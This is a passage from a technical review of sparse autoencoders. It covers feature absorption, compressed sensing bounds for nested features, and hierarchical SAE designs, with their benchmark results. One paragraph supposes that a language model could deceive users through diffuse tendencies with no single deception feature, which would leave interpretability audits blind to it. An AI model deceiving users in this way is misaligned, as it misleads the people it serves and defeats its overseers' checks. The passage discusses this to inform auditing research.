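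They also looked for signs of crowding in trained SAEs. If thousands of latents covered one curve, many would have nearly identical directions. Few did in the Gemma SAEs. In one of these SAEs, they checked the latents with near-duplicates and found that the duplicates never fired. An SAE trained on InceptionV1 had many more near-duplicates, though some could be redundant copies. Bhalla and colleagues, however, found that several latents shared each curve in Llama 3.1 8B. Curves therefore take up extra latents, but it is unresolved whether they take up enough to keep an SAE from finding rare features.

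### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs were approaching a complete list of features, we would expect a larger SAE to keep the latents of a smaller one and add new ones until no features were left to find. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They were looking for canonical units, their term for a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it can be split into simpler ones).

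Their first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Since testing every combination would take too long, the researchers used the cosine between decoder directions as a shortcut. For GPT-2, they treated a latent as new if its cosine with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

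By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE had no similar latent. On inputs where this latent fired, the smallest SAE's error was 22% higher than on other inputs, compared with 13% for the second-smallest. The smallest SAE's dictionary was therefore incomplete. There was no sign that the larger ones were complete either, as the error fell with every doubling in size, from 2.72 for the smallest SAE to 1.14 for the largest.

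The remaining latents resembled ones in the smaller SAE, which fits the finding of Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues that many features reappear in dictionaries of every size. But some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To study these, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary.

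The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. To test whether such parts made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size.

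Leask and colleagues conclude from their meta-SAE results that latents in large dictionaries are often not atomic, but nested features could also explain those results. If "Einstein" is a child of "scientist" and "famous person", an SAE with absorption would give it a direction that contains both parents, and a meta-SAE would recover them. The Einstein latent would be redundant only if its direction contained nothing else. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the remainder could include a component specific to Einstein, although some of it could reflect the small number of parts allowed for each direction.

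No single dictionary size gives a complete list of atomic features, because small dictionaries miss features and large ones contain entries that partly repeat others. It is also doubtful that such a list would be unique, since Korznikov and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that works best for the task. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they don't rule out that another method could find canonical units.

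### Knowledge without a feature

More fundamentally, a list of features may not be able to describe everything a network represents. Engels and colleagues adopt Lewis Smith's weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that at least some features are directions. In their version, an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a remainder that may have no such structure. The strong version, which Lewis Smith doubts, is that a network consists entirely of a finite set of such directions.

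The strong version would fail if a system could act on knowledge that it does not store as a separate item. For example, a chess program may choose a move because it scored best in a search through thousands of positions. The program has to record the choice, but it can do so without needing to represent the reason anywhere. Similarly, a language model might deceive users through many small tendencies, without any feature for deception.

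This possibility also weakens Olah's estimate of how many features are missing, which assumed that Claude has a feature for each coffee shop and street corner it knows. A model could instead identify a coffee shop by a combination of broader features, such as its neighbourhood, its type and parts of its name. A thousand features can be combined in groups of five in about 8 trillion ways, so a model could know about far more things than it has features.

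Some directions might also have no meaning that an auditor could recognise. If a network counts how many times it has repeated an internal step, the count could have its own direction without corresponding to any property of the input. Researchers usually label latents by looking at the texts that activate them, which would explain very little in this case.

Later layers can use only what the activations contain, so a complete description of the activations would leave out no information, but that information would still have to be interpreted. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function predicts the squared length of an activation almost perfectly, as one would expect if the activation were a sum of many nearly orthogonal features. This is some indirect evidence that the description could consist mostly of directions. But even a full list of directions would not show what the network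 does with them. An auditor who found no feature for deception in a complete list could not conclude that the model never deceives anyone, although finding one would be a good reason to investigate further.

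## How much data each assumption requires

If features are nested, an inactive parent rules out all its children, so nested features should be easier to recover than independent ones. How much easier depends on whether a researcher wants to reduce the number of dimensions, the number of activations or the amount of computation. Someone who already knows every feature's direction needs activations with enough dimensions to tell which features are active, and mathematicians have proved that fewer dimensions are enough when the features form a tree. Their proofs don't apply to learning unknown directions, which requires a large number of activations. Processing each activation also takes computation, and a tree can either raise or lower the amount.

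### Counting the possible active sets

Take a network with 16,384 features, the number in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard artificial data, and an input on which 34 of them are active. If any 34 features can be active together, identifying the right set takes about 348 bits, or the answers to 348 yes-or-no questions:

log₂ C(16384, 34) ≈ 348

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

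Now suppose the features form one binary tree, in which each feature has at most two children and can be active only if its parent is. The active features then form a connected subtree that includes the root. To describe this subtree, we can start at the root and ask two questions about each active feature: is its left child active, and is its right child active? For 34 active features, that makes 68 questions. Many sequences of answers would give the wrong total, so the exact number is lower:

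log₂ [C(68, 34)/35] ≈ 60

The quantity in square brackets is a Catalan number. It is the exact count only when the tree has at least as many levels as there are active features, as *Forest Sparsity for Multi-channel Compressive Sensing* (2012) explains. A balanced binary tree with 16,384 features has about 14 levels, so the true figure is slightly below 60.

Specifying which features are active takes about ten bits per active feature if they can be chosen freely, but less than two if they follow the tree. The gap widens as the network grows, because doubling the number of features adds 34 bits to the total for a free choice and almost nothing to the total for the tree.

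The saving depends heavily on the tree's shape, however. The table gives the cost of the same 34 active features under different arrangements.

| Arrangement of the 16,384 features | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| No structure | 348 |
| One root with all the others as its children | 339 |
| One tree with ten children per feature | At most 147 |
| 128 binary trees, ten of which contain active features | At most 106 |
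| One binary tree | At most 60 |

With 128 trees, about 48 of the 106 bits specify which ten trees are involved. Many trees are more realistic than one, because a passage of text usually concerns several unrelated things at once. Features that belong to no tree still require about ten bits each.

### From bits to dimensions

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of measurements. Reading features from an activation is the same problem. If x is the list of n feature strengths, of which k are nonzero, and the columns of W are the feature directions, then the activation is h = Wx. Each of the activation's m dimensions is one measurement available for finding x.

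Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, worked out how much a tree reduces m. They required W to approximately preserve lengths:

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

This is the restricted isometry property, where δ is a small number. It has to hold only for the lists x that the model allows and for certain sums of them. If it holds for the difference between two allowed lists, those lists must produce clearly different activations, so even a noisy activation leaves little doubt about which list is right.

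According to a theorem of Blumensath and Davies that Baraniuk and colleagues used, a random W almost certainly has this property if m exceeds a constant multiple of

ln(2A) + k ln(12/δ)

where A is the number of allowed active sets. With no structure, A is C(n, k), and m has to be of order k log(n/k). With a binary tree, ln A is itself at most proportional to k, so m only has to be of order k, however many features the network has.

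The second term in the formula accounts for finding the strengths of the active features, and the tree doesn't reduce it. In the example with 34 active features and δ = 0.1, the two terms are 242 and 163 without structure, and 42 and 163 with one binary tree. The tree therefore cuts the number of bits by a factor of almost six but the required dimensions by only about half.

An experiment by Baraniuk and colleagues gave a similar ratio. They used signals of 1,024 values, made of five smooth pieces with jumps between them, and described them with wavelets, which capture detail at successively finer scales. Wavelets form a tree because a jump that produces a large value at a fine scale also produces large values at the coarser scales above it. The standard method, CoSaMP, repeatedly estimates the strength of every wavelet and keeps the largest. The researchers changed it to keep the connected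 subtree that best fits these estimates. Applied to features, this version would keep a weak reading for "mammal" if "dog" had a strong one, but discard a reading for "poodle" if nothing else on its branch was active.

The tree method recovered the signals almost perfectly from 3k measurements, while CoSaMP needed 5k. In another test, each time the signal's length doubled, the standard method needed about k more measurements, while the tree method needed no more. With noisy measurements, the tree method was about as stable with 3.5k measurements as CoSaMP was with 5k.

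### Whether a better method could do without the tree

If the lists are exactly sparse and there is no noise, m = 2k is enough in principle, even without a tree. In the example, that would be 68 dimensions. But recovery then requires searching for the sparsest list that fits, which is computationally infeasible in general, and small amounts of noise can ruin the result. Stable recovery therefore requires the logarithmic factor in k log(n/k).

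Do Ba and colleagues proved that this requirement is unavoidable for methods that must also work on lists that are only approximately sparse. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) notes that the result applies even to methods with unlimited computing power. It also gives a simpler limit, that m can't be less than k, so a tree method that needs only a constant multiple of k is close to the best possible.

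*Information Theoretic Limits for Standard and One-Bit Compressed Sensing with Graph-Structured Sparsity* (Barik and Honorio, 2018) derives lower limits on the number of measurements needed for trees and other structures, by comparing the number of possible signals with the information that the measurements can carry. These limits match what known methods need, except for a factor of log k. The general formula also includes a term of g log(n/g) for g separate groups of active features, since a group could start anywhere among the n features. Nested features need somewhat fewer measurements, because each group has to start at the top of a tree.

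Other results are less favourable to trees. *On Model-Based RIP-1 Matrices* (2013) shows that if W has to preserve the sum of absolute values instead of the sum of squares, a tree lowers the requirement only slightly, to order k log(n/k)/log log(n/k). The paper also proves that matrices of this type can't do better. *On the Fundamental Limits of Recovering Tree Sparse Vectors* (2013) shows that even with a known tree, no method can reliably identify all the active features if they are too weak relative to the noise. The required strength grows with √(log k).

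### What the proofs take for granted

All these guarantees assume that the tree is known in advance. *Structured Sparsity* (Kyrillidis, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2018) states the result for a connected subtree "of a given tree". Nobody has such a tree for a language model, except for the parts of the vocabulary that WordNet covers.

The guarantees also assume that the directions are known and behave like random ones. A network's directions come from training, and checking whether a particular W has the restricted isometry property is computationally intractable in general. Some plausible dictionaries clearly lack it. If a dictionary lists complete vectors for "animal" and "dog", scaled to length 1, their cosine is 0.71. If one activation equals the "animal" vector and another equals the "dog" vector, the squared distance between their lists of strengths is 2, but the squared distance between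 the activations is only 0.59. If the dictionary instead lists "animal" and an orthogonal refinement, the same comparison between its two vectors gives exactly 2 for both distances. The theory therefore suits a list of refinements much better than a list of complete concepts.

### Learning the directions

Learning a dictionary takes many activations, and a dictionary that fits them may not fit new ones as well. *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues, 2013) bounds the gap between a dictionary's average loss on N training activations and its average loss on all activations from the same source. The loss is half the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The bound shrinks roughly as √(log N/N) and grows with the size of the dictionary.

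Seibert, Kleinsteuber and colleagues (2014), in *On the Sample Complexity of Sparse Dictionary Learning*, gave explicit constants. With an L1 penalty of unit weight and activations of length at most 1, the gap is almost certainly no more than about

2√(β ln N/N) + √(β/N), where β ≈ 0.27md

Here m is the number of dimensions and d is the number of latents. The largest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained had m = 512, d = 131,072 and N = 8 billion activations, which gives a bound of 0.50. The loss itself can never exceed 0.5, because leaving every latent off is always an option, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take almost a trillion activations. SAEs evidently learn interpretable latents from far fewer, so the bound is too pessimistic to help anyone decide how much data to use.

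It is still useful for comparing the two models, because it makes no assumption about which features fire together. Nesting would lower it only by reducing md, the number of free values in the dictionary. A rule about when children may fire doesn't remove any of these values. Requiring each refinement to be at right angles to its parent removes one value per child, leaving 511 of each child's 512.

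Placing all of a parent's children in a small shared subspace would save much more. For example, 100 children with separate directions in 512 dimensions require 51,200 values. If they all lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, 5,120 values describe the subspace and 1,000 describe the children's positions in it, about eight times fewer in total. Gribonval and colleagues show that constraints of this general kind tighten the bound. The saving comes from assuming that siblings share a few dimensions, which they could do without being nested.

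More data also wouldn't prevent absorption. The absorbed dictionary has a lower loss than the correct one, so more data would only make a standard SAE more likely to learn the absorbed one.

### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

Several recent papers study when an SAE recovers the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that features fire independently and with equal probability. It analyses a simplified SAE with no offsets or sparsity penalty and the same weights for encoding and decoding. It proves that this SAE recovers all features in the limit where they become so rare that practically every activation contains at most one.

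Outside that limit, the SAE can miss features that are present. In one of their examples, three features have directions 120 degrees apart and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

Nested features violate both assumptions. They don't fire independently, and no activation contains "dog" alone, however rare the features are, because "animal" is always active too.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a new training method recovers the features from artificial activations that are sparse sums of features with nonnegative strengths, under further conditions. The method controls how often each latent fires by adjusting its offset during training, instead of using an L1 penalty or a top-k rule. On language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, a practical version learned more consistent latents than a top-k SAE. Consistency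 is easier to measure than correctness, because it only requires training the same SAE twice.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define success as consistency between training runs. An SAE is identifiable if two runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and latent values, apart from the order and signs of the latents. They prove that this holds approximately when reconstruction is good, the dictionary nearly preserves lengths for the combinations of latents that occur, and the sets of latents that are active together are varied enough.

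The last condition requires that, for every latent, two randomly chosen activations have some chance of sharing that latent and no other. A correct dictionary of nested features can't meet this condition, because any two activations with "dog" also share "animal". The absorbed dictionary can, because its "dog" latent fires without its "animal" latent. The theorem could therefore guarantee that every run finds the same wrong dictionary, so agreement between runs is not enough to show that the dictionary is right.

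Nelson and colleagues also tested how well SAEs identify active features once they have good directions. They trained each SAE on about 82 million artificial activations generated from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Feature strengths could be negative, which put the standard top-k SAE at a disadvantage. The table compares pairs of training runs by dictionary agreement, the average cosine similarity between matched directions, and latent agreement, the overlap between the sets of active latents.

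| | Dictionary, artificial data | Latents, artificial data | Dictionary, Pythia-160M | Latents, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard top-k | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Full method with a five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

In the second row, the artificial dictionary was nearly right, but the active latents agreed only about half the time. A slower search using the same dictionaries raised the agreement to 0.91, so the simple encoder caused the low agreement. The compressed sensing results describe good decoders, so an ordinary SAE's encoder may need more dimensions than they suggest, or may fail in cases they cover.

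The full method was almost perfect on the artificial data but no more consistent than the standard SAE on the language model Pythia-160M. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training the method. Dependence between real features is another possible reason, since most of the artificial features fired almost independently.

These theorems concern flat SAEs and mostly assume unlimited data, so they don't show whether a hierarchical method would learn from fewer activations. Researchers could test this directly by training flat and hierarchical SAEs on the same artificial features, using perhaps 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion activations, and counting how many rare features each finds at each dataset size. A comparison at a single size can't distinguish a method that learns faster from one that ends up with a better dictionary.

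### A rare feature five levels down

For rare features, the main difficulty is seeing them often enough. Suppose a parent feature fires on 1% of tokens. It divides evenly into four children, each child into four more, and so on for five levels. One of the 1,024 features at the bottom, a leaf, then fires on

1% × (1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.00098%

of tokens, or one in 102,400. For the leaf to appear 100 times, an SAE needs about 10 million activations. The figure is the same if the leaf has no parent and fires independently at this rate.

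The table covers the 10.24 million activations in which the leaf appears 100 times, assuming that it is nested.

| Activations examined | Number | The leaf is present in |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,240,000 | 1 in 102,400 |
| Those with the top parent | 102,400 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Those with the ancestor two levels below it | 6,400 | 1 in 64 |
| Those with the leaf's immediate parent | 400 | 1 in 4 |

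If the leaf were independent, it would appear in about one of the 102,400 activations that contain another feature with a 1% firing rate. A hierarchy reduces the number of activations to search, but the leaf is no more common overall.

Searching only the activations that contain the leaf's top parent removes most false alarms. Suppose each activation has 512 dimensions and about 33 other active features, with nearly random directions and a strength of 1. These features disturb the reading for the leaf by about √(33/512) ≈ 0.25. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, a latent that fires when the reading exceeds 1 will catch about 50 of the leaf's 100 appearances. It will also produce about 420 false alarms across all 10 million activations. Only about four of those will be in activations with the top parent, so more than 90% of its firings there will be correct. In a real network, the leaf's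 relatives would also be concentrated in these activations and might cause more false alarms.

A hundred appearances are enough for only a rough estimate of the leaf's direction. Suppose someone had already identified the activations that contain the leaf. They could estimate its direction by averaging those activations and subtracting the average of similar activations without the leaf, but some noise from the other 33 features would remain. The estimate would have a cosine with the true direction of about 0.48 after ten appearances, 0.87 after 100, and 0.98 after 1,000. Getting 1,000 appearances requires about 100 million activations under either model.

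These numbers are small by current standards. In the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, this leaf would appear about 78,000 times. If an SAE trained on that much data missed the leaf, a lack of spare latents or a flaw in the training objective would be a more likely cause than a lack of examples.

A researcher who knows the parent feature could still save work by collecting text on its subject and training a small dictionary on the 102,400 relevant activations instead of all 10 million. But the network would have to process enough text to produce those activations, unless the researcher could find suitable text with less computation, such as by searching for keywords.

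### Computation per activation

A standard encoder calculates a score for every latent. With 512 dimensions and 16,384 latents, this takes about 8.4 million multiplications. A method that starts at the root of a binary tree and examines only the children of active features needs 69 scores for 34 active features, or about 35,000 multiplications. With ten children per feature, it needs 341 scores. Some hierarchical architectures save computation this way, but modern chips handle large, regular calculations so efficiently that the saving in time can be much smaller than the saving in multiplications.

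When such a method misses a feature, it never examines the features below it. If it detects each active feature 95% of the time, it will recognise all five ancestors of the leaf in the earlier example only 77% of the time, and it will not examine the leaf in the other 23% of cases.

A method can avoid this risk by scoring every feature before choosing the best subtree, but then using the tree adds computation. Baraniuk and colleagues' method works this way and was generally slower than CoSaMP. The running times were comparable only at around 3k measurements, where the tree method needed fewer rounds.

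Features with several parents could make the choice harder still. Kyrillidis and colleagues explain that choosing the best groups of variables is NP-hard when the groups can overlap in any way, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case. They describe an efficient algorithm for groups whose overlaps form a tree.

### The price of a wrong tree

Baraniuk and colleagues proved that if the active features almost fit the assumed structure, the recovery error grows only in proportion to the mismatch. If the features don't fit the tree at all, the number of dimensions required rises back to k log(n/k). Even with more dimensions, a method that assumes the tree finds only the best approximation that fits it.

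That approximation can be very poor. In a binary tree with 14 levels, a tree method must include 14 features to represent one leaf. If it is limited to 34 active features, it can represent two leaves from opposite halves of the tree, but not a third from a different quarter. A flat method with the same limit could represent 34 unrelated leaves. If the assumed ancestors aren't active, the tree method's output also includes features that are absent from the input.

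Recording a tree takes little data. Naming a parent for each of 16,384 features takes 14 bits per feature, or about 229,000 bits in total. By the earlier count, one binary tree saves about 288 bits per activation, so after about 800 activations it would have saved as many bits as it takes to record.

Establishing that the tree is correct takes much more data. If a child appears 100 times and its parent is active every time, the true rate of exceptions could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 appearances. For the rare leaf, that means about 30 million activations, three times as many as it takes to see the leaf 100 times.

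## Methods that build in a hierarchy, and how they perform

The gains that compressed sensing theory predicts depend on having the right tree. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal take theirs from WordNet for hierarchical concept pursuit, an image classification method that describes a picture by a path from a broad concept to a narrow one. No such tree exists for most language model features, so other researchers have designed SAEs that learn a hierarchy during training. These designs make different assumptions about what a hierarchy is.

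### Matryoshka: broad features first

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, make the weakest assumption, that broad features should come before narrow ones. The latents have a fixed order, and several prefixes of the list must each reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. With prefixes of 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, the reconstruction part of the loss is

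loss = ‖h − ĥ₁₂₈‖² + ‖h − ĥ₅₁₂‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂₀₄₈‖² + …

where ĥ₁₂₈ uses only the first 128 latents. The SAE doesn't record which latent is the parent of which.

The prefixes discourage absorption. Suppose an SAE has two latents and must also reconstruct activations with the first one alone. As before, 20% of inputs contain "animal" without "dog", and 5% contain both. If the first latent is "animal" and fires on every animal, using it alone leaves an error of 1 on each dog, or 0.05 on average. If the "dog" latent has absorbed "animal", the first latent doesn't fire on dogs, and the error on each dog is 2, or 0.10 on average. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the loss, but reduces the sparsity penalty by only about 0.000002 at the setting Chanin and colleagues used.

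This protection works only if some prefix contains the parent but not its child. If "animal" and "dog" both fall between positions 513 and 2,048, every prefix contains both or neither, and absorption lowers the loss just as it does in a flat SAE.

The prefixes also cause some hedging, because a short prefix is a dictionary too small to hold every feature. In the two-latent example, ignoring offsets and the sparsity penalty, the loss is smallest when the first latent contains 0.12 parts "dog" to one part "animal", half as much "dog" as in the earlier single-latent example. Reconstructions of cats then include a little "dog". In a larger dictionary, a "cat" latent could cancel this by including a negative amount of "dog", which would move the two siblings' directions further apart.

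### H-SAE: a small autoencoder for each latent

Mark Muchane and colleagues put the hierarchy into the architecture itself. In their H-SAE, which they describe in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, every top-level latent has a small autoencoder of its own. The top level is an ordinary top-k SAE that keeps 32 latents per activation. For each of these 32, the H-SAE projects the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions, selects one of 16 or 64 sublatents there, and maps the result back. The reconstruction is the sum of the 32 top-level directions and the 32 corrections:

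ĥ = sum over active latents j of (zⱼdⱼ + correctionⱼ)

This design assumes a hierarchy of exactly two levels. A child latent can fire only with its parent, only one child of each parent can fire at a time, and all the children of a parent share a few dimensions. The last assumption comes from the geometry that Park and colleagues found in the output vocabulary. The loss also includes the error of the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1, so that parent latents are meaningful without their children.

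Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on one billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. The activations came from Wikipedia articles, and about half the tokens were in English. For comparison, they trained ordinary top-k SAEs on the same data. At each size of the top level, the H-SAE reconstructed activations more accurately, and replacing the original activations with its reconstructions harmed Gemma's predictions less.

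An H-SAE with 64 sublatents per top-level latent matched an ordinary SAE with about 32,000 latents while using a quarter of the computation, which implies that it had about 8,000 top-level latents. Scoring those takes about 19 million multiplications per activation, and the 32 small autoencoders add just over 1 million, compared with about 75 million for scoring 32,000 latents.

The H-SAEs also showed less absorption on the first-letter test, and their absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. Absorption can still occur because the top level is a flat SAE, so nothing prevents "dog" from becoming a top-level latent and absorbing the "animal" direction.

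Flat SAEs often learn separate latents for the same thing in different languages, such as a French full stop and an English one. To measure this, Muchane and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight latents that fired most strongly on the last token of each version. English and French shared 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the flat SAE. For French and Spanish, the figures were 5.1 and 4.4. All six language pairs shared 0.7 to 0.9 more latents in the H-SAE. An H-SAE can represent the language in a sublatent, which may be why its strongest latents match across languages more often.

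The sublatents are often sensible, but many are not subtypes of their parent. One top-level latent for marriage fires on English text and on the Serbian and Hindi words for a wedding, and its sublatents include "divorce" and "engagement". A "Bay Area" latent has a sublatent for Stanford. In these cases the H-SAE has found parts of a topic rather than kinds of a thing, so the sublatents satisfy the definition of nesting based on firing but not the one based on word sets.

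### Matching pursuit: one latent at a time

An ordinary SAE's encoder scores all its latents at once. *From Flat to Hierarchical*, by Costa and colleagues, replaces this encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one after another. It starts with the whole activation, picks the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with it, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. If an activation contains "animal" at strength 2 and "dog" at strength 1, and the two directions are orthogonal, the algorithm picks "animal" first. Only the "dog" component remains, so it picks "dog" next.

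After each step, the remainder is orthogonal to the latent just chosen. Matching pursuit therefore suits a hierarchy whose different levels are orthogonal, which is the conditional orthogonality that Costa and colleagues proposed. Another step never increases the reconstruction error, so a researcher can change the number of latents after training. But the method is slow, because its plain form scores the whole dictionary 32 times to choose 32 latents.

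The researchers tested the method on 11 artificial parent concepts, three of which had three children each, for a total of 20 concepts. Concepts on different levels were orthogonal, and the researchers varied the overlap between concepts on the same level. With little overlap, an ordinary SAE and a BatchTopK SAE showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative cosine similarities that the true concepts lacked, as expected if siblings cancel each other's hedging. Only matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the overlaps within them. With heavy overlap, it also failed, first on both the levels and the overlaps, and then mainly on the overlaps.

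Matching pursuit had an advantage in this test because the data had exactly the geometry the method assumes. Costa and colleagues present it as a tool for one kind of structure rather than as a better SAE in general, and they warn that it may be poorly suited to flat or entangled features.

On four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, the matching pursuit SAE explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. On CLIP's vectors for pictures and captions, ordinary SAEs mostly learned latents that fired only on pictures or only on captions, while the matching pursuit SAE learned more latents that fired on both.

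Results on a language model were less favourable. Cao and colleagues trained several types of SAE on GPT-2 small and found that matching pursuit had more absorption and more splitting than an ordinary top-k SAE. Choosing latents one at a time doesn't prevent absorption. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are orthogonal, both have strength 1, and the dictionary contains a latent that points along their sum. That latent's dot product with the activation is 1.41, against 1 for the "animal" latent, so the algorithm chooses it first. This leaves nothing to explain, so the "animal" latent doesn't fire.

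### The feature forest: links between separate dictionaries

None of these methods learns from the data which latent belongs under which. Matryoshka and matching pursuit record no parents, and an H-SAE fixes each sublatent's parent before training. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that learns the links along with the latents. It trains four SAEs together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Every 5,000 training steps, it links each latent to the most similar one in the next smaller SAE, usually measured by the cosine between their encoder directions. It leaves the 20% of latents with the weakest matches unlinked.

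The researchers add a small loss that penalises the difference between a parent latent's contribution to the reconstruction and the summed contributions of its children. They also randomly swap parents for their children during training, at a rate of 5%, so that the two become interchangeable.

In this forest, a parent is a coarse version of its children. Each SAE reconstructs the whole activation by itself, so a "dog" latent in a larger SAE should represent the complete dog, including "animal". In an H-SAE, a sublatent instead adds a refinement to a parent that is also active. If the true features consist of a parent plus a refinement, "animal" and "dog" should differ by that refinement, and the extra loss works against this difference. The loss has a weight of only 0.01, so the conflict is probably minor.

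The links between parent and child latents are also loose, and Luo and colleagues report that a child can still fire without its parent. One of their trees starts with a latent for time, which divides into daily and longer timescales. The daily branch divides into latents for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day.

The comparison pairs each SAE in the forest with a separately trained SAE of the same size and nearly the same L0, using 100 million activations from Gemma 2-2B. In the table, a higher absorption score means less absorption.

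| Latents | Absorption score, separate | Absorption score, forest | Explained variance, separate | Explained variance, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.613 | 0.612 |
| 4,096 | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 8,192 | 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.684 | 0.685 |
| 16,384 | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.712 | 0.710 |

At 16,384 latents, the forest's score is half as far from a perfect 1, and reconstruction is almost unchanged. The smallest SAE, which has no parents, does not improve.

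### Tree SAE: when a link is real

Cao and colleagues also learn the links, but they put all the latents in one dictionary and strictly enforce the rule that a child can fire only if its parent does. Their Tree SAE has two or four levels. Each latent below the top level has either a parent on a higher level or a dummy parent that is always on. As in a Matryoshka SAE, each level must reconstruct the activation together with all the levels above it. During training, the researchers regularly move children that never fire to parents that have large errors or fire often.

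Cao and colleagues justify this design by pointing to the false parents described earlier, such as the latent for expressions of time that fired weakly whenever a latent for political parties did. If the loss measures only the final reconstruction, a parent can fire on its child's inputs and contribute nothing relevant. They show in a simplified model that the stage-by-stage loss prevents this, because the parent has to explain part of the child's inputs before the child can help.

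Choosing parents by direction alone also produces false ones. For example, one latent fires on "Monday", and its parent fires on expressions of time. When the researchers trained a probe for the "Monday" latent, the parent's direction was only the third most similar to the probe. A latent for the tokens "Mon" and "Poly", which seems to detect number prefixes, came second. It would be the better parent by this measure, although it has nothing to do with days.

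They therefore counted a link as real only if it passed both tests. For each of 100 sampled parents, they trained probes for the children and checked whether the parent's and child's directions were both among the five most similar to the probe, out of 24,576. Tree SAEs had far more such pairs than top-k, Matryoshka or matching pursuit SAEs, partly because their training pushes linked latents towards passing the test. Some of the Tree SAE's links still failed it.

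The geometric test also assumes that a child's probe involves the parent's direction. If "dog" adds a direction orthogonal to "animal", the best probe for dogs may rely almost entirely on the new direction, so a true parent could fail the test.

Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and better than top-k SAEs. They also reconstructed activations better than both, with the same total number of latents and almost the same L0. But they had more latents that never fired than the other designs did.

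### SynthSAEBench: 16,384 known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, the artificial data described earlier, so that researchers could check latents against known features on a realistic scale. The standard version puts 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Each of the 128 trees has one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, so 10,880 of the features are in trees. Siblings never fire together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The most frequent feature fires 40% of the time and the rarest 0.05%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B.

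They trained five architectures, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million activations. They set L0 to values from 15 to 45 and repeated every setting five times. To score an SAE, they matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and calculated how well the latent's firing predicted the feature's.

| Method | Identifying features | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Best SAE, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88 | Poor |
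| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Matching pursuit | Poor | Best |
| Supervised probes | F1 score of 0.974 | Not applicable |

An F1 score of 0.88 could mean, for example, that a latent misses 12% of its feature's occurrences and that 12% of its firings are false. Raising L0 reduced the misses but added false firings, so no setting fixed both problems. The probes' score isn't directly comparable, because the probes had the advantage of labels. The researchers also tested the probes on the 4,096 most frequent features but scored each latent on whichever feature it matched best.

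Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction because it uses accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations, which is unrelated to the trees. For the same reason, it explained more of the variance when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, while every other architecture explained less. It was also one of the worst of these SAEs at identifying features, so reconstruction alone would have been a poor basis for choosing between them.

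This also helps to explain why the result differs from that of the 20-concept test, where matching pursuit had few concepts to choose from and few accidental overlaps to use. A real network is probably closer to the crowded case, if it uses superposition as heavily as most researchers suppose.

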